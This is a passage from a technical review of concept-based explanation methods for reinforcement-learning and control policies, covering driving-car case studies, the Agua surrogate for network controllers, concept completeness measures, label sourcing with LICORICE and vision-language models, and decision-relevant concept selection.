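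The two announcements differ slightly on what went wrong. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", while Tomov writes that the car was detecting the cyclist properly. Both could be true if the car's perception system detected the cyclist and passed this information to the backup, but the planner had no input for it.

Of the road cases, this one matters most for safety because the driver trusted the planner too much. A person who has watched a car stop for a cyclist ten times will probably expect it to stop an eleventh time. If only the backup is stopping the car, a layer of protection has been lost without anyone noticing. MIT News suggests that a driver who knows this could slow down or take control sooner.

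But the case is less impressive as a test of concept explanations, because an engineer could have reached the same conclusion before the drive by reading the list of the planner's inputs. The driver could also have learned as much from a printed warning that the planner ignores cyclists. Still, someone who has never seen the list can learn this from the dashboard at the moment it matters.

If a planner does receive information about cyclists, the same reading could be the concept predictor's mistake. Extra caution would still do little harm, but an engineer who tried to fix the planner because of that reading could waste a lot of time.

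### The parked cars

The third case, involving parked cars, supports the bottleneck less strongly. Kenny and colleagues ran it with CW-Net's parallel variant, so the readings did not influence what the car did.

Such a display is hard to judge as an explanation beside a row of parked cars, because a high value for "close to another vehicle" is probably correct there regardless of why the planner acted. Repeating the drive with the parked cars moved, or at a greater distance from them, could show whether they affected the car's behaviour.

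One advantage of the parallel variant is that the original planner still chose the path, so any fault the team found came from that planner, not the wrapping.

Three cases are enough to show that a concept display can correct a driver's beliefs, but not how often it will. To estimate that, the team would have to count how often the display misled the driver as well as how often it helped. With a precision of 23%, the display could have misled the driver many times.

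Researchers who knew how CW-Net worked were also in the car and could help interpret a reading or propose a test. A driver in ordinary traffic has a few seconds to decide whether to trust the dashboard reading, and can't test it by getting out and removing a cone, as someone can on a closed track.

### What 120 people believed

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken account of the car's behaviour. Agreement averaged 3.37 when participants saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 when they did not.

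The average ratings in the two conditions were 1.58 standard deviations apart (d = 1.58). By convention, researchers call an effect size of 0.8 large. If the ratings in both conditions followed bell curves of the same width, then about 87% of the time a randomly chosen person who had the explanation would agree less with the mistaken account than a randomly chosen person who didn't have it.

So the explanations clearly weakened a false belief among people who had no part in developing the system, but did not eliminate it. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, the average moved from fairly clear agreement to mild disagreement.

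Rejecting a wrong explanation is also easier than finding the right one. Someone can stop believing the cone theory and still be unable to predict what the car will do at the next junction. The display gave people an alternative explanation, which might have lowered their agreement with the cone theory whether or not the alternative was true. If the dashboard had shown a nonexistent pedestrian as the reason for the stop, some people would probably have given up the cone theory just as readily. Testing a group with deliberately false concept readings would show how much of the effect depends on the explanation being correct.

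Another limitation of the study is that the researchers asked about an account they knew to be wrong, so any movement away from it counted as an improvement. On a real drive, the driver's first guess will sometimes be right and the dashboard wrong. An explanation persuasive enough to shift beliefs by two points could then lead the driver to abandon a correct belief, which matters more for a system with so many false alarms.

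### Predicting what the car will do

The later studies partly address this. MIT News describes them as larger online simulation studies in which non-experts tried to predict what an autonomous vehicle would do in real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions.

Prediction is a better test than agreement because predictions can be checked against what the car did. A misleading explanation should make predictions worse, so people don't score better just for changing their minds. Using situations from public roads also makes the results less dependent on a few memorable incidents on a test track. But MIT News doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the improvement, and a statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter to a driver.

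Better predictions also don't prove that people understood the car's reasons. If the "approaching stopped vehicle" bar rises before every stop, a viewer can learn to expect a stop when it rises, even if its name is wrong. An unlabelled warning light driven by the planner's braking score might work just as well. Comparing the two displays would show whether the names help. Names might be most useful in a new situation, because they may suggest which object to watch, while a light can only warn of a stop.

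None of these studies measured crashes, which should be too rare on a private track with a trained safety driver to be a useful measure. It would be more practical to measure how early drivers take control when the planner is about to fail, and how often they do so unnecessarily. The cyclist case is one encouraging example of a driver changing behaviour at the wheel. But the online participants could give the explanation their full attention, while a driver has to look away from the road to read it.

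## Can a separate concept model explain a policy that it does not control?

Some operators cannot or do not want to replace any part of their policy. An engineer can instead build a surrogate by recording the policy's inputs and decisions and training a second model to reach the same decisions through named concepts. CW-Net's parallel variant also leaves the policy unchanged, but it only displays concepts, whereas a surrogate has its own decision head, which shows how the concepts could combine to produce the decision.

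### What 95% agreement can hide

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity. If f is the policy, f′ the surrogate and n the number of recorded inputs, then

fidelity = (number of inputs for which f′(x) = f(x)) / n

Suppose a video service uses a policy to choose the picture quality. The viewer's player keeps a few seconds of video in a buffer, so that playback can continue if the network slows down. The policy chooses low quality whenever recent downloads were slow. Someone trains a surrogate, and it learns to choose low quality whenever the buffer is shrinking. Slow downloads usually shrink the buffer, so the two mostly agree:

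| Situation | States | Policy | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow downloads, shrinking buffer | 200 | Low | Low |
| Fast downloads, steady buffer | 750 | High | High |
| Slow downloads, steady buffer | 30 | Low | High |
| Fast downloads, shrinking buffer | 20 | High | Low |

The surrogate's fidelity is 950 / 1,000, or 95%, yet it gives the wrong reason even for the 200 low-quality choices it reproduces. An operator who believed its explanation might enlarge the buffer and then find that the policy still chose low quality. Only the 50 disagreements distinguish the two explanations, and they lower the fidelity by just 5 percentage points. The operator can produce more disagreements by testing the policy on made-up states with slow downloads and a full buffer.

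Average fidelity can also hide failures in rare but important states. If a car brakes in 5% of recorded moments, a surrogate that never brakes has 95% fidelity overall but 0% on braking. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, a driving-simulator study, points out that earlier work on distillation (training one policy to imitate another) typically examined general behaviour, not whether the meaning of braking was preserved.

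### How Agua builds its surrogate

*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds concept surrogates for three neural networks used for internet tasks. Gelato sets the picture quality of live television streams. Aurora handles congestion control, setting how fast a computer sends data over a shared connection. LUCID detects attacks that flood a server with traffic. Although LUCID is a classifier trained on labelled examples, the method treats it the same way as the other two.

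The main alternative was Trustee, which imitates a network with a decision tree over its raw inputs. Trustee's tree for Gelato had 195 decision points, and 61 after pruning. To find out why Gelato had picked low quality in one particular state, an operator had to follow seven tests on quantities such as the buffer level and the size of a piece of video at different past moments. Agua's explanations use phrases like "rapidly depleting buffer" instead. It builds them in five steps:

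1. A language model reads a survey paper about the field and summarises what influences decisions. It then lists the key concepts behind each possible output. A program removes concepts with very similar descriptions, and the operator edits the rest.
2. For each recorded input, which is a table of numbers such as the last ten download times, the language model fills in a template. The template asks how each quantity started, how it changed and how it ended.
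3. A text embedding model turns every description and every concept into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. A score below 0.2 gives the concept the label "low", a score from 0.2 to 0.6 "medium", and anything higher "high".
4. A small network learns to predict these labels from the controller's own embedding of the input. The controller's weights stay frozen.
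5. A weighted sum learns to turn the predicted concepts into the controller's output, with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

The final lists had 16 concepts for streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for attack detection. The attack detection list needed little editing, but the operator had to add concepts to the streaming list and cut and adjust concepts in the congestion control list.

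This design has almost the same structure as a wrapped policy, since it combines a frozen encoder with a concept predictor and a new decision head. However, the new head's output goes to the operator instead of the network.

Once trained, Agua no longer needs the language model. It multiplies each predicted concept level by its weight and ranks the results. In the case that had needed seven tests, Gelato had chosen low quality even though the buffer was recovering. Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation", with a small contribution from "recent network improvement". The recorded inputs fitted this description, as the time to download two seconds of video had risen from one second to three and then fallen back to two. Agua can also do this calculation for an option the controller rejected. Here it indicated that medium quality would have needed more "moderate network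 throughput". Patel and colleagues concluded that Gelato gives more weight to throughput than to the buffer.

Gelato may well have chosen low quality because the network had got worse, but checking the download times confirms only that it had got worse, not that this was the reason for the choice. Running Gelato on the same state with the download times held at one second would be a much better test.

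The labels are also rather imprecise, because a description can resemble a concept that isn't true of the input. "Increasing packet loss" and "decreasing packet loss" differ by a single word, so one description could easily resemble both. In an example that Patel and colleagues print, the throughput stays at its maximum throughout, but the language model lists both "moderate network throughput" and "stable, high network throughput" as matching concepts. Agua deletes that list before it compares the texts, which helps, but the description comes from the same model. When the team wrote their own descriptions of 16 streaming inputs, a little over 72% of the five strongest concepts matched those from the language model's descriptions, which is decent agreement on a very small sample.

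### What the fidelity figures are worth

Patel and colleagues summarise Agua's fidelity as 93–99%. The detailed results, all on inputs held back from training, run slightly higher at the top:

| Task | Trustee, full tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 94.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Congestion control | 21.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Attack detection | 99.1% | 99.6% | 100% |

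Congestion control stands out because Trustee's tree matched Aurora only about one time in five. Patel and colleagues attribute Agua's better match to its concepts, which they think can express in a few terms what a tree needs many measurements to express. But Agua also had the advantage of reading Aurora's embedding, which Aurora's network produces after most of the computation for choosing an action, while the tree starts from the raw measurements.

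High fidelity is also weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random concept vectors. Agua is less prone to this problem than some designs because its concept predictor trains only on the concept labels, and training the decision head does not change it. But the predictor still passes the decision head probabilities for three levels of each concept, and these 24 numbers for Aurora and 48 for Gelato could allow considerable leakage.

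When Patel and colleagues used only a few concepts, Agua did about as well as a program that always guesses the controller's most common output. Fidelity rose as they added concepts, then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the added concepts capture the reasons behind the controller's decisions. However, random concepts also produced a rising curve in the image experiments, so the curve alone isn't enough to show this. A useful control would be to train the concept predictor on arbitrary functions of the embedding instead of the concept labels. If fidelity stayed near 93%, the named concepts would account for little of it.

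In *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) described a prototype for Gelato that reached 98% fidelity, compared with 94% for Trustee. They added that fidelity does not measure how useful an explanation is in practice, so they used practical problems to assess usefulness.

### Debugging a congestion controller

The most detailed case concerns Aurora, which at each step reads recent statistics on delay, throughput and lost data and multiplies its sending rate by a factor between one half and two. An operator noticed that its throughput varied widely even when the network seemed stable.

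Aurora adjusts its rate every few milliseconds or faster, so explaining each decision separately would have been impractical. Patel and colleagues instead ran it with varying amounts of competing traffic, selected the important intervals and used Agua to average the concept contributions over each one. Aurora held a steady rate when "volatile network conditions" was absent. It cut the rate sharply when "rapidly increasing latency" (a growing delay before data arrives) was dominant, even while the network was stable. The rate recovered with "decreasing packet loss".

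The team inferred that Aurora had too little context to judge whether a rise in latency was serious. They added average latency to its inputs and lengthened its history from 10 steps to 15. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000075 and increased the training term that encourages exploration, to help training converge with the larger set of inputs. The retrained Aurora stayed close to the link's full capacity, while the original kept oscillating.

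The operator ended up with a better controller, but the result is less convincing as evidence for the explanation because the team changed four things at once. A lower learning rate might have steadied Aurora without any extra information about latency, and a longer history might help a controller with almost any fault. Retraining with only the new training settings, and then with only the new inputs, would separate these possibilities. An even easier test, which needs no retraining, would be to replay the original Aurora's inputs with the small rises in latency smoothed out and see whether the sharp cuts disappear.

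Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when several routes lead to the same output, an explanation of this kind "may not reflect the actual reasoning of the original model". The Aurora case fits a more modest goal, using a surrogate to identify what to investigate.

Some uses of a concept model don't require its explanations to be faithful. Network conditions on Gelato's streaming platform changed between 2021, when its training data was collected, and 2024. Patel and colleagues tagged recordings from both years with their dominant concepts, identified the kinds that had become more common, and retrained Gelato on those alone. This version served viewers better than one retrained on all the new data, which still hadn't matched it after more than 10 million training steps. The concepts only had to sort recordings into useful groups. Comparing this version with one retrained on a random subset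 of the same size would show how much the sorting contributed.

### Does the list of concepts leave anything out?

Agua explains every decision with the same fixed list of concepts. If Aurora also reacts to something not on the list, such as the time since its last rate change, the surrogate has to attribute that effect to whichever listed concept tends to occur with it. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, criticise Agua for assuming that its list is complete without offering a way to check. Patel and colleagues suggest that low fidelity would be one warning sign, but a surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs using a list that covers only a small part of what the network represents.

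They propose to measure that coverage directly. Each concept has a vector in the embedding space, and together the vectors span a flat subspace, which contains every point that some combination of them can reach. Projecting an embedding z onto this subspace gives ẑ, the part of z that the concepts can express. Completeness is the share of the variance that survives the projection:

κ = Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − mean(ẑ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − mean(z)‖²

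Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, one with a variance of 9 and the other with a variance of 1. A concept that points along the first covers 90% of the variance, and a concept that points along the second covers 10%. But if the policy bases its decisions entirely on the second number, the second concept would be the useful one, despite its lower score. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss features that vary little but strongly affect decisions. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing concepts by their effect on decisions, as in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

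By this measure, Agua's concept lists looked very incomplete, scoring 13.3% for streaming, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection. But the embeddings had 3,096 dimensions, many of which may hold mostly noise, and in tests on artificial data the score fell as dimensions were added. So Niedermayer and colleagues devised a second score, based only on the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It is the largest share of the total variance that the concepts can cover almost completely. Congestion control scored about 76%, which they call "substantial" completeness. Streaming and attack detection scored between 58% and 64% (the paper gives two different values for each), which they call "moderate".

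The second score has a serious flaw, which is that eight random vectors would probably score about as well as the eight concepts. As with Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concepts, almost any eight vectors will completely cover the eight directions in which Aurora's embeddings vary most. The 76% therefore mostly reflects how much of the variance fits into eight directions. The score can't be used to judge the concepts unless it is compared with the score for random vectors.

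It is also unclear which representations the scores describe. An embedding size of 3,096 for all three systems would be surprising, since different teams designed the controllers for different jobs. The embeddings may come from a text model like the one Agua uses for labelling. If so, the scores describe written summaries of the network's condition rather than what the controllers compute. The criticism of Agua is sound either way, but the measure doesn't yet resolve it.

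### Taking the concepts from the policy

Another way to avoid an incomplete list of concepts is to extract concepts from the activity inside the policy instead of writing a list. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) do this in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, using networks that play Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman from images.

They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activity A as the product of two tables, U and V, that contain no negative numbers. Each row of V is a recurring pattern of activity, and U gives the amount of each pattern in each case. For example, activity of (4, 2, 3) could be two parts of the pattern (2, 1, 0) plus one part of (0, 0, 3). Because the patterns cannot cancel each other out, they often correspond to recognisable parts of a picture.

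The surrogate consists of several weighted sums, each with only a few non-zero weights. For each state, it selects one sum and uses it to predict the action. A person therefore has only one short sum to read for each prediction, although a full explanation would also have to cover why the surrogate selected that sum.

Besides testing overall agreement, Bekkemoen and Langseth report that the weighted sums rely on the same features as the original policy and capture its behaviour in critical states, which are roughly those where the choice of action matters a great deal. In Pong, for example, the choice can matter a great deal when the ball is about to pass the paddle, whereas most moves are harmless while the ball travels away.

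Pong also shows why it is worth checking which features a surrogate uses. Delfosse and colleagues' agent followed the opponent's paddle, but a surrogate that followed the ball would almost always choose the same actions. The surrogate would then give a wrong explanation of the agent that seems more sensible than the correct one.

Concepts taken from the policy have no names, and neither do CMQ's, so someone has to guess from the pictures what each pattern stands for. Anyone can read Agua's concepts, but the controller may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

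### Matching single neurons to concepts

Researchers can also look for concepts in the policy's own neurons, without using a surrogate. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) did this in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for small networks that play blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. They began with simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground", and joined them with "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, they searched combinations of up to five concepts for the one that best matched the states in which the neuron was active.

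Jaccard similarity measures how well a neuron matches a concept. It divides the number of states where the neuron is active and the concept is true by the number where at least one of these holds. If each holds in 100 states and both hold in 90, the similarity is 90 / 110, or 0.82. Like the F1 score, it ignores states where neither holds.

The blackjack network estimates the value of sticking (taking no more cards) and of hitting (taking another), and the agent picks whichever is higher. Three of its neurons had these matches:

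| Neuron | Best-matching concept | Similarity | Weight for sticking | Weight for hitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | +0.371 | +0.157 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |

Neuron 28's effect on the choice depends on the difference between its two weights. With a hand of 20, when sticking is sound play, the neuron had an activity of 2.04, so it added 2.04 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44, to the lead of sticking over hitting.

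Jiang and colleagues then changed the input so that a neuron's concept became false. When they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, neuron 28 switched off and the agent hit instead of sticking. In the landing task, neuron 5 had a long formula involving position, speed and tilt. Moving the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left changed the neuron's activity from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fired its main engine instead of the left one.

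These tests show that the neurons respond to the inputs as their formulas predict. They are weaker evidence that the neurons cause the actions, because a new input can change the activity of every other neuron too. Any competent blackjack player hits on 14 and sticks on 20, and so would a network without neuron 28. When the dealer's card changed from 9 to 5, neuron 17 switched off and the agent went from hitting to sticking, but while active the neuron had contributed only about 0.12 to hitting's lead over sticking. Other neurons may have caused most of the change. Setting neuron 17 to zero without changing the cards would isolate its effect.

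The advantage of this method over a surrogate is that it describes parts of the network that chooses the action, rather than a second model that might work differently. But it explains the network one neuron at a time, and 64 separate formulas are hard to combine into a reason for any particular move. People also had to write all the basic concepts by hand, which is much easier for a blackjack hand than for a street.

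A concept may also be spread over many neurons, none of which matches it well. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to look for concepts in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes read a concept, such as the number of targets still empty, from weighted sums over many neurons, so they can find a concept that no single neuron represents. The policy may not use that concept, though. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the network's activity along the probe's direction and see whether the agent moves differently.

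## Where do the concepts and their labels come from?

If a policy trains for a million steps and its concept loss needs the true values of ten concepts at every step, it needs ten million labels. At two seconds per label, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take almost three years to supply them. Kumar and colleagues paid just under four cents per label to label faces in 2009, and at that price ten million labels would cost nearly $400,000. Many policies train for far longer, such as those in Grupen's games, which trained for 25 million steps.

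An engineer can reduce this cost by finding a cheaper source of labels, by labelling fewer states or by using fewer concepts.

### Four sources of labels

People can label almost any concept they can see, including ones that are hard to define, such as "pedestrian about to cross". But they get tired and disagree, as the crowdworkers did over reddish-brown birds. They are also bad at estimating exact quantities, such as the speed of a ball in pixels per frame.

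A simulator can provide labels without manual labeling, and they are usually exact, but they cover only what the program tracks. It may track a pedestrian's position but have no variable for whether the pedestrian intends to cross. For old video games, researchers have to work out which parts of the memory hold each object's position. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) note in *LICORICE* that this adds a small amount of error.

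Engineers can also label recorded data using rules, such as the three-metre limit for "close to another vehicle". The same rule applies to every scene, but its threshold is partly arbitrary, since a car 2.9 metres away is hardly different from one 3.1 metres away. Any mistake in the recorded distances also carries over to the labels.

The newest source is a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe three ways to get labels from one. The engineer can measure the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the concept's name, have the model locate the named object in the picture, or ask it a yes-or-no question about whether the concept is present. These labels take little effort to produce, but the model can get even obvious ones wrong.

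### How much harm wrong labels do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the harm from wrong labels by flipping a random share of the training labels in two sets of photographs, the familiar bird set and a set of animals.

| Labels flipped | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: task accuracy | Animals: concept accuracy | Animals: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
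| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the bird model still got 85% of the concepts right but almost none of the species. The average concept accuracy is misleading because the damage was very uneven. About a quarter of the concepts fell to 40% accuracy, which is worse than chance, while the rest stayed near 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all in the quarter that fell.

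Correcting the concept values could not fully repair the model, because its decision head had also learned from bad values. With every concept set to its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but the one trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1%.

Some changes to training reduce the harm from mislabeled concepts. Park and colleagues used an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. This raised accuracy on the bird data by about four percentage points at 20% noise, but by only one at 40%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one that proved much more resistant to randomly flipped labels.

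However, real errors are rarely random. If a rule misses every cyclist at night, the concept predictor can learn to miss them too, and it will then score well against the faulty labels. Random errors tend to show up as low accuracy, but finding a consistent error requires checking a sample of the labels against an independent source.

### How LICORICE chooses what to label

LICORICE reduces the number of states that need labels. Collecting all the labels at the start of training would miss states that only a better policy reaches, such as those with finished soup in Grupen's kitchens. Consecutive states are also nearly identical, so labelling all of them is wasteful.

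Ye and colleagues therefore divide the label budget into rounds, usually between two and five. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep a small random share of the states it visits, usually 10%. Collect four to ten times as many states as the round's budget can label.
2. Train five separate concept predictors on the labels gathered so far.
3. Send the states on which the five disagree most for labelling, in small batches. Retrain the five after each batch, and continue until the round's budget runs out.
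4. Train the policy's own concept predictor on all the labels from this and earlier rounds.
5. Freeze the concept predictor and train the decision head by reinforcement learning, with the PPO algorithm. The improved policy then collects the states for the next round.

For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement is

α(s) = 1 − (share of the predictors that gave the most common answer)

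If three predictors estimate that a door is open and two that it is closed, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0 and the state probably isn't worth labeling. For a continuous quantity, such as speed, LICORICE uses the variance of the five estimates. If all five agree on a wrong estimate, this method will skip a state that needs a label.

Because of the freezing in step 5, rewards can't pull the concept values away from their labels, as they can when both losses train the policy jointly. But a decision head that keeps training through several rounds can get stuck in habits it formed when the concepts were still poor. In the two hardest games, the researchers therefore trained a new decision head from scratch at the end, using the loss

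L = L_PPO + β · KL(π_old, π_new)

The KL term measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's in the same state, and β was 0.01. This penalty keeps the new policy roughly within the states that the labels cover. Without it, the new policy might find a different way to play and reach states where nobody had checked the concepts.

### What a few hundred labels bought

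Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five tasks in which the policy sees only images. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced. In DoorKey, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. In Dynamic Obstacles, it has to reach the goal without touching two moving balls. The other two tasks are the Atari games Boxing and Pong. They compared LICORICE with a policy trained jointly on both losses, with a label for every state.

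| Task | Concepts | States labelled, every state | States labelled, LICORICE | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simpler method | Concept error, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 36% | 0.02* |
| DoorKey | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 89% | 5% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 5% |
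| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 24% |

Rewards are percentages of the reward a policy earned when given the true concept values. The simpler methods had the same labeling budget as LICORICE but used it on the first states encountered, on random states, or on the states with the most disagreement at the start of training. The starred error is a mean squared error because the CartPole concepts are continuous.

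LICORICE needs far fewer labels, and its rewards match those of the fully labelled policy, which earned between 97% and 100%. Choosing states carefully mattered much less in some tasks than in others. In Boxing and Pong, even the simpler methods got close to the full reward, and LICORICE mainly made the concepts more accurate.

The method's success depends on several of its parts. With only one round of labelling, the CartPole reward fell to 53%. Without the random thinning of states, the DoorKey reward fell to 78%. Without the selection by disagreement, the Dynamic Obstacles reward fell to 58%, although that figure varied widely between runs.

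The reward is a poor guide to whether a policy has had enough labels. In Pong, with only 1,000 labelled states, the policy earned 99% of the full reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these may have been near misses that hardly affect play, such as an error of one pixel, since Pong's concepts have hundreds of possible values and the researchers counted an estimate as wrong unless it matched exactly. Still, an engineer who stopped collecting labels once the reward levelled off would have stopped far too early for anyone who wanted to use the concepts to understand the policy.

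The budgets also understate the labelling work, because Ye and colleagues count one state as one label however many concepts it has. Pong's 5,000 states needed 35,000 values, which would take a person about 19 hours at two seconds each. Ye and colleagues instead took the labels from the games' own data, as a stand-in for a person who makes no mistakes. A real person would struggle to label several of the Pong concepts, such as the paddle's "jerk" (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values.

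### Can a vision-language model replace the person?

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, label the states that LICORICE selected. They gave it written instructions for each task, such as how to number the grid squares and recognise an open door.

| Task | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o's labelling error | Trained policy's concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6% | 0.24* | 0.25* |
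| DoorKey | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 88% | 13% | 13% |
| Boxing | 22% | 79% | 98% |
| Pong | 13% | 87% | 71% |

GPT-4o labeled concepts reasonably well on small grids but poorly elsewhere. In CartPole, it read the cart's position and the pole's angle almost perfectly, but not their speeds, which it had to work out by comparing several frames. It was also wrong 38% of the time about whether the door in DoorKey was open, while random guessing would be wrong about half the time.

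Using more of these labels did not reliably help. In Dynamic Obstacles the reward was 93% with 200 labelled states and 88% with 300, and in Boxing it fell from 34% to 22% as the number of labelled states tripled. Extra labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but reinforce consistent ones.

Results for images are more mixed. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three vision-language models with human labels. On photographs of birds, the best model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On computer-generated images of simple coloured shapes, no model had a precision above 32%. They suspect that these images are too unlike the models' training data. This is a concern for policies trained in simulators, because simulator images are also computer-generated.

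These results are dated, because vision-language models have improved quickly. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a model adapted to Pac-Man read the player's position correctly in all 138 checks during play, and the full set of visible ghosts in 131 of them. It also copied 18 of 20 complete maps without an error. However, the checks came from only three games, so many of the scenes were similar. Naming a square on a 25-by-21 map is also easier than naming a pixel. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and two somewhat newer models on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, still found that such models often misidentify objects. Engineers should therefore measure a model's error on each concept in their own task instead of relying on its general reputation.

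In *AtariBench* (2026), policies trained for a single game beat every vision-language model in 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could compare them. A small trained policy is also much faster, so it makes sense to use the vision-language model to label concepts and a trained policy to choose actions. *ConceptTree* (2026) does this for a robot arm. GPT-5.1 answers a yes-or-no question about each concept while the researchers build the dataset, and the robot then works without GPT-5.1. *ConceptTree* uses yes-or-no questions instead of similarity scores because the answers are more reliable for the state of an object or the relation between two objects.

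A few labels from people can correct many labels generated by a model. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, keep the vision-language model's embeddings but discard its labels and have an expert label 340 pictures instead. For a new picture, the method estimates each concept from the labelled pictures whose embeddings are closest, and calculates how uncertain the estimate is. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

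| Pictures | Best model using only machine labels | Ordinary concept model, 340 labelled pictures | Embeddings plus 340 labelled pictures | Ordinary concept model, all pictures labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The combination beat both options that required fewer resources on every dataset. The model that scored 0.57 on the shapes still had an F1 score of 0.96 on the task, so its task performance didn't reveal how poor its concepts were.

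Nobody has shown that this works for a policy, whose states keep changing as it learns. It would fit well with LICORICE, though, which selects the most useful *states*, because it can direct an expert to the most uncertain *concepts*. *CDE* (2025) is more cautious. Its robot policy learns from a vision-language model's output but treats that output as noisy and never bases its actions on it directly.

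### Which concepts are worth having?

Using fewer concepts also reduces the number of labels needed, and a short list is easier to read. But it is hard to know which concepts the policy can do without. Testing every possible list would mean training a policy for each, and even 12 candidate concepts allow 4,096 lists.

Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), the method in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this. It is based on the principle that states with the same concept values should share the same best action, because a policy that sees only the concepts can't tell those states apart.

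Their example has four states in a ring. The agent can stay where it is or move one place left or right, and it earns 1 point for each step it spends in state 1 or 3. Only one yes-or-no concept is allowed.

| State | Reward | Best action | "Even number" | "Divisible by three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stay | No | No |
| 2 | 0 | Move | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 | Stay | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | Move | Yes | No |

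With the concept "even number", the agent can play perfectly by staying on odd numbers and moving on even ones. "Divisible by three" doesn't distinguish state 1, where the agent should stay, from states 2 and 4, which it should leave. The best policy with this concept is to keep moving until reaching state 3, so the agent leaves state 1 unnecessarily. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average total reward is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

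To handle larger problems, DRS needs a measure of how different two states are. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error of a concept list, ε, is the largest distance between any two states that have the same values for every concept on the list. If V\* is the total reward of the best possible policy and V_c that of the best policy that sees only the concepts, then in every state

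V\* − V_c ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

If the concepts never group together states with very different prospects, restricting the policy to those concepts can reduce its reward by only a limited amount. In the ring, "even number" has an error of 0, so the bound correctly implies that no reward is lost.

For "divisible by three", the bound is very loose. Staying in state 1 is worth 10 and staying in state 2 is worth 8.1, so ε is 1.9 and the bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, while the actual loss is at most 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in games, the multiplier on ε rises from 200 to 20,000. The bound is therefore a good reason to keep ε small, but it can't be used to predict a policy's reward accurately.

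### How the selection works

DRS starts from a list of candidate concepts and a trained policy without concepts. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the trained policy, record the states it visits and estimate their Q-values with a neural network.
2. Compute the distance D between pairs of recorded states, and note which pairs have different best actions.
3. Choose k concepts so that the pairs they fail to separate have the smallest possible total distance. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs with different best actions, or slightly fewer if no list can manage that.
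4. Train a new policy that sees only the chosen concepts.

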